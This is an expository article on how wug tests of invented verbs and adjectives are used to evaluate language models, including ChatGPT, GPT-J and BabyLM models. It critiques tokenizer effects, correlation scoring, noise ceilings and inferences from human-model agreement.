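Suppose a child knows 50 verbs, 20 of them irregular. The limit on irregular verbs is 50 ÷ ln 50, or about 12.8, so the child does not yet treat "-ed" as a general rule. With 200 verbs, 35 of them irregular, the limit is about 37.7, so the child now treats "-ed" as a general rule.

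### From one right answer to a range of preferences

A 2003 study by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes changed what researchers compare models with. They gave adults several dozen invented verbs and asked for the past tense, then for ratings of possible forms on a seven-point scale. The ratings varied by degrees, even for regular forms. For example, every English verb that ends in a sound such as "f" or "sh" is regular, and people rated "-ed" forms higher for invented verbs with such endings. A single rule that treats all unfamiliar verbs alike would not produce this difference.

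After this study, a good model of the past tense had to add "-ed" to new verbs and also reproduce how strongly people prefer one form over another.

Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell revived the debate in 2018 with a more modern network, which learned real verbs almost perfectly and agreed fairly well with Albright and Hayes's participants on the invented ones. A year later, Maria Corkery and colleagues found that this agreement varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

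### Invented words and large models

Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), in *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, gave the test to ChatGPT in English, German, Tamil and Turkish. For English, they took 50 short irregular verbs and changed one or two letters in each to similar-sounding ones. They asked 28 volunteers to complete a pair of sentences for each new verb. For "veed", one sentence would be about people who veed all the time, and the other about them doing so yesterday.

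The most common human answer was the regular form for all 50 English verbs. Weissweiler and colleagues counted a model's answer as correct if it was among the k most common human answers, where k was 1, 3 or 5. A program that always added "-ed" with the right spelling would therefore score 100% in English even when k was 1. A single volunteer's answer matched the other volunteers' most common answer only about two-thirds of the time in English and German, and 37% of the time in Tamil.

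ChatGPT did much worse than systems built for inflection, especially in English. The simplest of those systems, which looks for changes to the beginnings and endings of words, inflected 96.6% of unfamiliar real words correctly after training on 10,000 English examples. ChatGPT also showed a real-word bias, a tendency to answer with an existing word instead of inflecting the invented one. This bias was stronger in languages with more training text, which may help explain why ChatGPT did best in German, not English.

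That version of ChatGPT is long out of date. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) compared six newer and older models with 160 people on the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. Overall, the models were about as accurate as people, and they scored higher in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek.

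The study tested whether a model's accuracy depends on how complex a language's grammar is or on how many people speak it. It used the number of speakers as a proxy for the amount of training text in each language, because the developers do not publish that amount in enough detail.

| Language | Grammatical complexity (0 to 1) | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.29 | about 1.5 billion |
| Spanish | 0.41 | about 488 million |
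| Catalan | 0.42 | about 8 million |
| Greek | 0.49 | about 12 million |

Pantelidou and colleagues conclude that the number of speakers is the better predictor. But both explanations predict that English will come first and Spanish second, and they differ only on the order of Catalan and Greek. For that pair, the number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text because, as the researchers note, Catalan has a strong online presence for its size. They also describe a 2024 study of ChatGPT in six languages that reached the opposite conclusion, that accuracy depends on how predictable a language's inflected forms are.

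The invented nouns were also quite close to real ones, because Pantelidou and colleagues made them by changing the first consonant of a real word, as in "rospital" and "bocket". A model could produce "rospitals" by analogy with "hospitals" without any general knowledge of plurals.

People and models can also differ in which patterns they extend to new verbs. In some Spanish verbs, such as *decir* ("to say"), the "I" form of the present tense (*digo*) shares its stem with the whole present subjunctive (*diga*, *digas*), while the "he" form (*dice*) has a different stem. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) compares Spanish speakers' choices for invented verbs with those of transformers whose training vocabulary was 10%, 50% or 90% verbs of this type. The choices of the 10% and 50% models depended significantly on how much an invented verb sounded like a real verb of this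 type, but the speakers' choices did not.

### The BabyLM past-tense task

The 2025 BabyLM Challenge reused Weissweiler and colleagues' English verbs and the volunteers' answers. For "veed", the volunteers answered "veeded", "ved" and "vode", in order of popularity. The software compares the model's probability for each form with the volunteers' preferences.

The score is a correlation, which participants often multiply by 100. Accuracy would be of little use because the regular form is always the favourite, so a model could score perfectly by always preferring "-ed". A correlation can also reflect how strong the preference is.

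Charpentier and colleagues describe the score as a correlation between the model's probability for each inflection and the distribution of human preferences. They do not specify which kind of correlation they use or which numbers go into a single calculation. There are at least three possibilities:

- Across verbs: take one number for each verb, such as the share of the regular form, and correlate these numbers over all the verbs.
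- Pooled: put every form of every verb into one long list and calculate a single correlation.
- Within verbs: correlate the forms of each verb separately and average the results.

The choice can reverse the result. Suppose four verbs each have one regular and one irregular form. The table shows how often people choose the regular form of each verb, and the probability that three hypothetical models assign to that form.

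| Verb | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 40% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 30% | 75% |
| 3 | 70% | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| 4 | 60% | 90% | 10% | 75% |

Model A gives the regular form the higher probability for all four verbs, and most people also prefer that form, so its accuracy is 100%. But its probability for the regular form is highest where people are least sure. Model B gives the irregular form the higher probability every time, but its probabilities rise and fall from verb to verb exactly as people's preferences do. Model C gives the "-ed" form the same probability for every verb.

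| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Correlation across verbs (regular form) | −1 | 1 | undefined |
| Pooled correlation (all eight forms) | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.91 |
| Average correlation within verbs | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The correlation across verbs measures how well a model predicts which verbs make people more inclined to use a form without "-ed", the question that Albright and Hayes raised. It does not measure whether the model prefers the right form, and it cannot be calculated for Model C, whose probabilities do not vary from verb to verb. The pooled and within-verb correlations mostly measure whether the model prefers regular forms, and Model C does very well on both.

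Small models' published scores rarely reach 0.3, and what this means depends on how the BabyLM correlation is calculated. If it is pooled or calculated within verbs, these models have not even learned to consistently prefer regular endings on new verbs. If it is calculated across verbs, they may have learned that preference but not the finer differences between verbs. One sentence in the task description would clarify which calculation is used.

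With so few verbs, chance can also affect the correlation. If it is calculated over 50 verbs, a model whose probabilities are unrelated to human preferences will score between about −0.28 and 0.28 in 95% of cases.

### How a tokenizer cuts up an invented verb

An invented verb is not in any tokenizer's vocabulary, so the model has to predict it as several tokens, each of which adds to the verb's surprisal.

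Suppose a tokenizer splits the three forms of "veed" as shown. An untrained network gives every piece 14 bits, as in the boxes example. The last column uses invented figures for a model with some training.

| Form | Pieces | Untrained (bits) | Trained (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| veeded | ve + ed + ed | 42 | 9 + 4 + 2 = 15 |
| ved | v + ed | 28 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| vode | v + ode | 28 | 8 + 11 = 19 |

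As in the boxes test, the untrained network ranks the longest answer, "veeded", last, although most people prefer it. This length bias probably explains why Edman and Fraser's model scored −16.2 on the past-tense task before any training. The same untrained model scored 41.7% on entity tracking, almost the same as Bylinina's untrained masked models, which is further evidence that answer length affects both tests.

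After rescaling to add up to 100%, the trained model's probabilities are 33% for "veeded", 65% for "ved" and 2% for "vode". If 70% of volunteers choose "veeded", 20% "ved" and 10% "vode", the correlation within this verb is about 0.14. If the tokenizer instead split "veeded" into "vee" and "ded", with 12 and 7 bits, the form would have 19 bits and its share would fall to 3%. The correlation would drop to −0.36, although the verb and the volunteers' choices would be the same.

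The second split also hides the ending, because a model that has learned "ed" as a sign of the past tense cannot use that knowledge on the piece "ded". In the first split, "veed" consists of "ve" and "ed", so it already looks like a past tense.

Edman and Fraser suggest another difficulty: some forms coincide with real words, as when the invented verb "scor" becomes "scored". A model will give "scored" a high probability because it has often seen the past tense of "score". They also think the task is hard because each verb has several possible forms, many of them irregular.

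Fusco and colleagues tested the effect of the tokenizer by training the same GPT-2 design on 10 million words with four different tokenizers. They also measured how well each tokenizer's cuts matched the boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. Their morpheme score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of true boundaries that the tokenizer finds with the share of its cuts that are correct.

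| Tokenizer | How it finds pieces | Morpheme score | Past-tense score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParadigmFinder | Looks for groups of stems that share a set of endings | 34.0 | −2.6 |
| MorPiece | Cuts where the Tolerance Principle allows it | 26.8 | 12.1 |
| Byte-pair encoding | Merges frequent neighbouring pieces | 23.5 | −5.0 |
| SylliTok | Cuts at syllables | 15.0 | −29.4 |

The syllable tokenizer came last on both measures, probably because past tenses such as "walked" have only one syllable and stay in one piece, so the ending is rarely a separate token. But the tokenizer that best matched the morphemes did no better than ordinary byte-pair encoding on invented verbs. If the correlation is computed across verbs, three of the four scores are within the range expected from chance.

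Edman and Fraser kept the standard pieces but gave the model information about every shorter piece each one contains, such as the "ing" in "doing". This raised scores on the related adjective test but did not help with the past tense, where models with the extra information averaged −0.3 and 4.0, compared with 6.3 and 1.3 for comparable models without it.

Meyer proposed a more thorough solution, in which the model learns how to divide words during training. Its probability for a word is the sum over all the possible ways to cut it:

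P(word) = sum over all cuts of P(pieces of that cut)

"Veeded" has six letters, so it can be cut in five places, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible divisions. A limit on the length of pieces rules out some divisions of long words. The model combines a list of common pieces with a component that spells out new ones letter by letter, so it can give any piece a probability. An awkward division such as "vee" and "ded" then has little effect on the word's total probability, because better divisions supply most of it.

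It is not clear whether this helps with invented verbs, because the 2026 challenge dropped the past-tense test. The pieces Meyer's models settled on were short and matched morpheme boundaries only to a limited extent.

### Scores of small models

The table shows past-tense scores multiplied by 100 for models trained on 10 million words. All the models are small in training text.

| Model | Past-tense score |
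|---|---|
| GPT-BERT baseline, mainly masked | 28.7 |
| GPT-BERT baseline, mainly next-word | 12.9 |
| Edman and Fraser's winning entry | about 6 |
| Fusco and colleagues' GPT-2 with byte-pair encoding | −5.0 |
| Dialogue models | −1 to −19 |
| Edman and Fraser's failed training run | −12.1 |
| Edman and Fraser's untrained model | −16.2 |

The dialogue models from *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* learned only from conversations between children and their caregivers. None of the seven versions scored above zero.

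Only the GPT-BERT baseline trained mainly on masked words stands out, and even its score is at the edge of what chance could produce across 50 verbs. The scores also shift with changes that should matter little. Edman and Fraser trained eight similar models with different combinations of training text, vocabulary size and masking method. Their "new" text replaced the speech addressed to children with artificial sentences, including paraphrases and contradictions.

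| Masking | Original text, 16,000 tokens | Original text, 40,000 tokens | New text, 16,000 tokens | New text, 40,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Adaptive | 23.0 | −10.0 | 18.0 | 6.3 |

The eight models' past-tense scores ranged from −10 to 29, while their BLiMP scores were all between 66.4 and 70.7. With the larger vocabulary, adaptive masking lowered the past-tense score by 28 points on the original text and raised it by about 2 on the new text. Edman and Fraser warn that the variance is too high to judge how much these differences matter.

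These unreliable numbers had considerable weight in the published 2025 human-likeness scores, which match a simple average of four results: reading, word learning, invented adjectives and invented verbs. For the mainly masked GPT-BERT baseline, the past-tense score of 28.7 contributed 7.2 of the 9.5 points. The other three results averaged 3.1.

Charpentier and colleagues found that average scores did not change over the first 10 to 50 million words of training, then rose fairly steadily. They suggest that the models may be moving from memorising forms, or applying patterns too widely, to real generalisation. A threshold such as Yang's would also produce a flat stretch before a rise, but so might a gradual weakening of the bias towards forms with few pieces. Tracking the probability of the regular form separately from the correlation would help distinguish these explanations.

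The flat stretch covers about as much language as the children in Berko's study had heard. Wilcox and colleagues' estimate of children's yearly input implies that a four-year-old has heard 12 to 28 million words and a seven-year-old 21 to 49 million, and most of the children Berko tested could already say "ricked". The children had an easier task, because Berko asked only for the regular form, while the BabyLM models have to match the preferences of adults. But the models had simpler input, because the regular past-tense ending is always spelled "-ed" in print, whereas a child has to recognise it as a "t" sound in "ricked", a "d" in "binged" and a separate syllable in "motted".

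## Turning invented adjectives into nouns

English has two common endings for turning an adjective into a noun, "-ness" (as in "selfishness") and "-ity" (as in "availability"). Linguists call this derivation rather than inflection because it makes a new word. A speaker could correctly turn an invented adjective such as "cormasive" into either "cormasiveness" or "cormasivity". The 2025 BabyLM Challenge used this choice as its second wug test.

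### Rules and remembered words

On one account, speakers choose a noun ending using rules they have learned about classes of words, such as "adjectives ending in '-ish' take '-ness'". A rule applies to any new adjective in its class, regardless of which particular words the speaker knows. On another account, speakers choose by analogy, comparing the new adjective with ones they remember and using the ending that the most similar ones take.

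Rules and analogy both predict "friquishness" for "friquish", because the known "-ish" adjectives all take "-ness". The past tense is a weak test for the same reason, since most English verbs are regular. The two accounts differ for a mixed class such as adjectives in "-ive", where "sensitive" becomes "sensitivity" but "manipulative" usually becomes "manipulativeness". A rule for the whole class gives every new "-ive" adjective the same ending, while analogy can give different endings depending on which known words the adjective resembles.

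### The study of GPT-J

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) used these mixed classes in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* to test whether rules or analogy better describes a language model. They chose GPT-J, a next-word model with 6 billion parameters, because its training text, the Pile, is public. This let them fit a simple rule-based model and a simple analogy-based model to the same text and check which one made the same choices as GPT-J.

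They used four classes of adjective. The last two columns give the number of different nouns of each kind in the Pile.

| Ending | Real example | Invented example | Nouns in "-ity" | Nouns in "-ness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | available | tegornable | 11,081 | 1,034 |
| -ish | selfish | friquish | 0 | 1,502 |
| -ive | sensitive | cormasive | 4,508 | 2,438 |
| -ous | luminous | momogorous | 1,372 | 2,450 |

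Yang's Tolerance Principle, applied to these counts, separates the regular classes from the mixed ones. The "-able" class has 12,115 nouns, so a rule could tolerate about 1,290 exceptions, and there are only 1,034. The "-ous" class could tolerate about 460 but has 1,372, and the "-ive" class could tolerate about 790 but has 2,438. The calculation is approximate because an adjective with both nouns is counted twice.

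Hofmann and colleagues used a program called UniPseudo to generate 50 invented adjectives for each class. The program strings letters together according to how often they follow each other in real adjectives of that class. The researchers checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns that could be formed from them appeared in the Pile. They then gave GPT-J each adjective in 12 different prompts, some containing only the adjective and an arrow, and used forced-choice scoring to find which noun the model gave the highest probability.

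The rule model was the Minimal Generalization Learner, which Albright and Hayes used in their 2003 work on the past tense. It compares pairs of known words, turns what they share into a narrow rule, and merges narrow rules into broader ones. It scores each rule for reliability and gives a new adjective the ending from the most reliable rule that fits.

The analogy model was the Generalized Context Model, which stores every known adjective with its noun and forms no rules. For a new adjective, it adds up the similarity to all the stored adjectives that take "-ity", does the same for "-ness", and picks the ending with the higher total.

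Hofmann and colleagues ran each model in two versions. The type version counts each word once, while the token version counts every occurrence, so common nouns have more influence in it than rare ones. The table gives the percentage of invented adjectives for which each version predicted the same ending as GPT-J.

| Ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
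| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

As expected, the regular classes do not separate the models. In the mixed classes, token-based analogy matched GPT-J best.

The models disagree on the noun for the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule model chooses "-ity" because it has a reliable rule that adjectives in "-tive" take that ending. Adjectives in "-lative" have 88 nouns in "-ity" and 27 in "-ness" in the Pile, so type-based analogy also chooses "-ity". But some of the closest neighbours have a very common noun in "-ness", such as "manipulativeness", which occurs 1,544 times, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". Token-based analogy therefore chooses "pepulativeness", as did GPT-J.

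However, the margins are small. With 50 adjectives in a class, the difference between 68.8% and 66.2% is little more than one word. Token-based analogy was significantly better than all three alternatives only for "-ous"; for "-ive", the token-based rule model was not significantly worse. Even the best model failed to match GPT-J on about three in ten mixed adjectives.

### Does GPT-J use rules for the regular classes?

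GPT-J might still use analogy for mixed classes and rules for regular ones, much as Pinker and Prince proposed for people. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with real words. If a rule produces "selfishness" afresh each time, the word's frequency in training should not matter.

They took adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns, and measured how much more probability GPT-J gave that noun than the missing one. They compared nouns that occur at most 10 times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. The difference was larger for the frequent nouns in all ten classes they examined and with every prompt. For 89.5% of 48,995 real adjectives, GPT-J also gave a higher probability to the noun that was more common in the Pile. They concluded that GPT-J stores individual nouns and does not use a rule for any class.

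This conclusion is too strong if a rule and a memory can work together. Training teaches a language model to give frequent words a higher probability, so a network that had learned the "-ish" rule would probably still be more confident about "selfishness" than about a rare noun. The result does count against the theory Hofmann and colleagues set out to test, in which regular forms are never stored. Their second piece of evidence is that, with one of the prompts, GPT-J chose "turgeishity" and "prienishity", which a strict rule for "-ish" would never produce.

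Frequency also mattered more in mixed classes than in regular ones, which the researchers consider a sign of analogy. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because they measured the relative increase in confidence. If frequency always added 1 point, a confidence of 2 would rise by 50% and a confidence of 5 by 20%, even without analogy.

The invented words may also have favoured analogy. Some, such as "cazardous" and "suspibious", differ from a real adjective by one letter, and a model that has seen "hazardous" thousands of times has an obvious word to copy.

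### How people chose

Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native speakers to choose between the two nouns. Each person judged half the adjectives, which gave 11 answers per adjective. The table shows the percentage of adjectives on which each model agreed with the majority.

| Ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.3 | 96.0 |
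| -ish | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| -ive | 72.0 | 68.0 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 63.2 | 44.0 |
| -ous | 56.0 | 52.0 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 50.3 | 40.0 |

Analogy that counts each word once best matched people's choices. Earlier research had also found that people extend a pattern according to how many different words follow it, not how often they hear those words. GPT-J behaved more like the version of analogy that counts every occurrence of a word. A person treats "manipulativeness" as one example of a noun in "-ness", while GPT-J treats it as something closer to 1,544 examples.

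A test of word familiarity supports the same conclusion. People tend to find a rare word such as "precancellation" familiar because they know its parts. Among 2,835 words that are rare in the Pile, people rated those with recognisable parts as more familiar than those without. GPT-J gave the words with recognisable parts slightly lower probabilities, and its probabilities followed word frequency much more closely than people's ratings did.

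The comparison with people is weak for the mixed classes because the volunteers hardly agreed. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.90 for "-ish" and 0.59 for "-able", but only 0.10 for "-ive" and 0.05 for "-ous". For "-ous" adjectives, 13 people leaned towards "-ity" and nine towards "-ness". When opinion is this evenly divided, one or two votes can change the majority.

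With 50 adjectives, random guessing would match the majority's choice on 36% to 64% of them at least 95% of the time. All the results for "-ous" fall in that range, and so does GPT-4's 44% for "-ive". These figures therefore cannot establish Hofmann and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4 is less human-like than GPT-J. They also tested the two models differently, asking GPT-4 directly which noun it preferred because they had no access to its token probabilities.

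Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge other limits. All the volunteers had a college degree, while much of the Pile is informal web text. The analogy model's vocabulary included every noun in the Pile, far more than any person knows. Some people may treat "-osity" as a single ending, which would explain why the volunteers chose "-ity" for "-ous" adjectives more often than the analogy model did.

### Scores of small models

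The BabyLM organisers used the same adjectives and human answers, and the same kind of correlation score as for the past tense. The table gives published scores multiplied by 100. All the models are from the 10-million-word track except the interaction-track baseline and the dialogue models.

| Model | Adjective score |
|---|---|
| GPT-BERT baseline, mainly next-word | 59.2 |
| GPT-BERT baseline, mainly masked | 2.7 |
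| Interaction-track baseline | 38.5 |
| Dialogue models | near zero or negative |
| Edman and Fraser's winning entry | 22.3 |
| Edman and Fraser's model with information about shorter pieces | 64.0 |
| Edman and Fraser's failed training run | 78.1 |
| Edman and Fraser's untrained model | 77.4 |

The highest scores came from a network that had learned nothing and one whose training had failed. A successfully trained network of the same kind scored 55 points lower.

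The tokenizer probably explains part of this, because it has already learned something about English endings. As with the past tense, an untrained network favours the form with fewer pieces. If the tokenizer has "ability", "ivity" and "osity" as single pieces but splits "ableness", "iveness" and "ousness" in two, the untrained network would choose "-ity" almost every time for "-able", "-ive" and "-ous". If "ishity" and "ishness" both take two pieces, it would have no clear preference between them.

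| Ending | Untrained network's share for "-ity" | Volunteers' average share for "-ity" |
|---|---|---|
| -able | 100% | 82.3% |
| -ive | 100% | 60.2% |
| -ous | 100% | 52.5% |
| -ish | 50% | 4.9% |

The correlation between these two columns is 0.92. The splits are invented, but counting the pieces in the 200 real pairs of nouns would be an easy check.

Other results suggest that the tokenizer matters. In all four of Edman and Fraser's comparisons, a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens scored higher than one of 40,000, by 9 to 39 points. Giving the model information about the shorter pieces inside each token raised its average score from 34.3 to 43.7 with one masking schedule and from 14.3 to 42.0 with another. This may be real progress, since such a model is given the information that "ability" contains "ity". But of their three entries, the one with this feature had the lowest BLiMP score, 65.6%,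 and still got the highest overall total, which they consider unfairly skewed.

The score is also unstable. The two GPT-BERT baselines in the table differ mainly in their mix of next-word and masked training, yet they score 56 points apart, and the past-tense test ranks them in the opposite order. Edman and Fraser report two adjective scores for their winning entry, 34.0 and 22.3, with identical BLiMP scores. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* warns that its own near-zero and negative scores could be misleading because they rest on few data points.

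These problems affected the 2025 human-likeness ranking. Edman and Fraser's untrained network has an average human-likeness score of 16.7 across its four results, about twice the 8.4 of their winning entry. Almost all of the untrained network's score comes from the invented adjectives.

Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between the adjective score and the number of training words. This would make sense if models start with high scores because of an accidental advantage from the tokenizer, lose that advantage, and then slowly learn which endings go together. Scores for each adjective class at each checkpoint would show whether this happens.

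### Longer training sequences

Developers cut training text into fixed-length sequences, and a model cannot use anything outside the current sequence. In *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?*, Salhan, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2025) varied this length from 64 to 8,192 tokens. They trained two kinds of network with about 125 million parameters on the 100-million-word corpus. OPT is a transformer, which looks back at each earlier token, while Mamba carries forward a compressed summary of earlier text.

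They report that OPT reached up to 90% on the "Wug" task with long sequences, and suggest that long sequences may help a model learn productive word formation. This is the adjective test, not the past-tense test, and it is scored by accuracy, not correlation, so guessing gives about 50%. All 32 of their final scores are multiples of half a percentage point, as expected for accuracy over 200 adjectives.

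The table shows some of the runs in which they raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) in proportion to the sequence length.

| Network | Sequence length | BLiMP (%) | Adjectives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 256 | 73.9 | 44.5 |
| OPT | 1,024 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| OPT | 4,096 | 56.3 | 90.0 |
| OPT | 8,192 | 55.1 | 66.0 |
| Mamba | 256 | 69.2 | 56.5 |
| Mamba | 1,024 | 67.3 | 57.5 |
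| Mamba | 4,096 | 69.6 | 49.0 |
| Mamba | 8,192 | 66.9 | 51.5 |

The 90% comes from a single run that had learned very little grammar. A second OPT run with the same sequence length but a constant learning rate scored 66%. All 12 OPT runs with sequences of up to 2,048 tokens scored between 44.5% and 50.5%, about chance level. Mamba did not improve with longer sequences, and its best score, 70.5%, came from sequences of only 128 tokens.

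The 90% run looks more like a failed run than one that learned morphology well. Its BLiMP score is close to that of Edman and Fraser's failed run (59.0%), and its entity-tracking score of 40% is close to that of their untrained model. If the software counts agreement with the volunteers' majority, 90% would beat type-based analogy, which averages 85% over the four classes, and GPT-J, which averages 76%. A network that can barely tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones is unlikely to have learned English word formation better than either.

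The training set-up makes a failure plausible. Every update used 64 sequences, so longer sequences meant fewer updates, with about 6,200 at 4,096 tokens and about 100,000 at 256. The learning rate at 4,096 tokens was also 16 times higher than at 256. A learning rate too high for the batch size caused Edman and Fraser's failed run. Salhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of sequence length from that of batch size, and that other learning rates might change the results. They also found that many models' adjective scores fell after early progress, and suggest stopping training after about 512 updates. An untrained network that happened to start with an advantage would produce the same pattern.

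*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* uses the best checkpoint for each task, which makes this problem worse. On the adjectives, the baseline models averaged 66.9% with this method, while a single checkpoint for all tasks scored 57.5%. Training on contrastively generated text raised the best-checkpoint average to 70.6%, but some of those checkpoints may have been early ones that had learned little.

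### Are 100 million words enough?

Hofmann and colleagues' counts from the Pile allow a rough estimate for a smaller corpus. The researchers equate 10,000 occurrences in the Pile with about one in 50 million words, so a noun that common would appear about twice in 100 million words. Multiplying the number of different nouns by their average frequency in the Pile and dividing by 5,000 gives their expected total occurrences in a corpus that size.

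| Ending | Occurrences of nouns in "-ity" | Occurrences of nouns in "-ness" |
|---|---|---|
| -able | 8,700 | 170 |
| -ish | 0 | 120 |
| -ive | 13,600 | 1,600 |
| -ous | 1,500 | 1,200 |

These figures could be almost four times too low. The Pile is about 800 gigabytes, or roughly 130 billion words at six bytes per word, whereas the conversion implies 500 billion. But the speech and children's stories in the BabyLM corpus probably contain fewer words like "luminosity" than web pages and scientific papers do. A 10-million-word training set would contain a tenth as many.

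The number of different nouns is the bigger limitation, especially for a learner that counts distinct words rather than occurrences. Most nouns made from "-ous" adjectives are extremely rare. Excluding the most frequent 5%, Hofmann and colleagues found that these nouns averaged 15 occurrences in the Pile for "-ity" and 73 for "-ness". If the 5% applies to each ending separately, about 70 common "-ity" nouns account for nearly all the occurrences, and the other 1,300 would together appear about four times in 100 million words. For "-ness", a model would be exposed to at most about 160 different nouns, and training on the same corpus again would not add new ones.

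For the regular classes, this is probably enough for either mechanism. A model that has seen even a few dozen nouns like "foolishness", and none in "-ishity", has consistent evidence for a rule and consistent examples to copy. For "-ous", a model can draw analogies from the 70 nouns of one kind and 160 of the other, but the split is far too even for a rule, because the Tolerance Principle would allow only about 42 exceptions among 230 nouns.

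The BabyLM score cannot show which mechanism a small model uses, because it combines all four adjective classes. Hofmann and colleagues' method would suit these models, since the whole training corpus is public and small enough to search quickly. Researchers could count the "-ity" and "-ness" nouns in the corpus exactly, fit the rule and analogy models to those counts, and compare both with a trained BabyLM model on only the "-ive" and "-ous" adjectives.

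## What agreement with human data can show

The reading and wug tests score a model by how closely its probabilities follow human data. Many researchers take a high score as a sign of a deeper resemblance to people. After adding these tests in 2025, Charpentier and colleagues wrote that they could say more confidently that the best training methods produce better cognitive models of language processing, as well as better results on language tasks.

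To get from "the model's numbers correlate with people's" to "the model has learned what people know", several other things have to be true:

- The correlation is high compared with the highest that the human data allow.
- It does not come from something simpler, such as word frequency, that affects both people and models.
- The human data measure the knowledge in question.
- The model uses that knowledge to produce its numbers.

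### An argument that runs backwards

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, wrote out the usual argument in formal logic. Their examples come from neuroscience, but the reasoning is the same:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with human behaviour.
3. Therefore, this model does what humans do.

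The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think nobody would explicitly defend its first premise for something as complex as the brain. Researchers do accept the reverse, that a model that does what humans do will correlate with human behaviour. Using that premise to conclude from a correlation that a model does what humans do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it rained because the street is wet.

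Guest and Martin also object that researchers count a model's successes as evidence that it is like a person, but don't count its failures as evidence against this. For example, changing a photo's pixels in ways that no person would notice can make an image-recognition network label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers rarely conclude from this that the network is unlike a person. Instead, they change its training or look for something human in the mistake.

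A correlation can still be evidence without being proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how often models that work differently from people would produce the same correlation. Suppose a human-like model would produce a certain match 90% of the time. If other models would produce it 60% of the time, the match multiplies the odds that a model is human-like by only 1.5. If they would produce it 5% of the time, it multiplies those odds by 18.

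### The noise ceiling

Human data contain noise, for example when a volunteer picks at random between two forms that both sound fine. Researchers measure the amount of noise with reliability, the correlation between two sets of measurements of the same items, such as the average reading times of two groups of readers. A reliability of 0.36 means that 36% of the variance reflects stable differences between the items and the other 64% is noise, which no model can predict.

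A perfect model would therefore explain 36% of the variance. Its correlation with the data would be √0.36 = 0.6, which is the noise ceiling. A model with a correlation of 0.3 reaches half the ceiling but explains 9% of the variance, a quarter of the possible 36%.

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) defines the ceiling for rating data in the same way, as the correlation between a perfect predictor and the human ratings. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* warns against treating the reliability itself as the highest possible correlation, which its literature review found to be the most common interpretation. Here, that mistake would put the ceiling at 0.36, and a model at 0.3 would seem to have reached 83% of it.

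Averaging over more people raises the reliability by a predictable amount. If single answers have a reliability of r, the average of k answers has a reliability of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This gives rough ceilings for the adjective wug test, in which 11 volunteers judged each invented adjective. The table uses the volunteers' agreement as the reliability of a single answer.

| Ending | Agreement | Reliability of 11 answers | Highest possible correlation |
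|---|---|---|---|
| -ish | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| -able | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| -ive | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| -ous | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Even a model that matched the volunteers' underlying preferences exactly would reach only about 0.6 on the "-ous" adjectives. The BabyLM score combines all four classes, and people agree strongly about how "-ish" differs from "-able", so the ceiling for the combined score is much higher.

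The reading score also has a ceiling. According to Yang and colleagues, the 2026 software divides the variance that surprisal adds by the variance that word length, frequency and other controls leave unexplained. If the controls explain 20% and surprisal raises this to 24%, the score is 4 ÷ 80, or 5%. With a reliability of 0.36, a perfect model could raise the explained variance only to 36%, for a score of 20%. Charpentier and colleagues plot human results beside BLiMP and (Super)GLUE scores but give no ceiling for reading, so readers can't tell whether a score of 8% is close to the limit.

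### Frequency as a shared cause

Word frequency affects both people's reading times and models' probabilities, which is why the reading test puts it in the baseline.

Bylinina's experiment with pictures shows how easily frequency can look like another cause. She tested her models on sentence pairs such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green". Models that began with picture-based representations of some words did better than ordinary ones, by about 3 percentage points when both nouns in a pair had pictures and about 1 point otherwise. This difference suggested that the pictures had helped with the words that had them.

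But the nouns with pictures were also the common ones. Among pairs of the most frequent nouns, 726 had pictures for both nouns and only 3 did not. When Bylinina weighted the two groups to have the same mix of frequencies, the gains were 1.2 and 1.0 points. The pictures helped the model overall, but the apparent link to particular words came from frequency.

### Whose behaviour the data describe

The reading times come from adults, while a BabyLM model learns from roughly the amount of language a child hears. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that this comparison confuses what children hear with how adults process language. Its author knows of no independent support for the possible reply that adult reading still reflects the statistics of the speech people heard as children.

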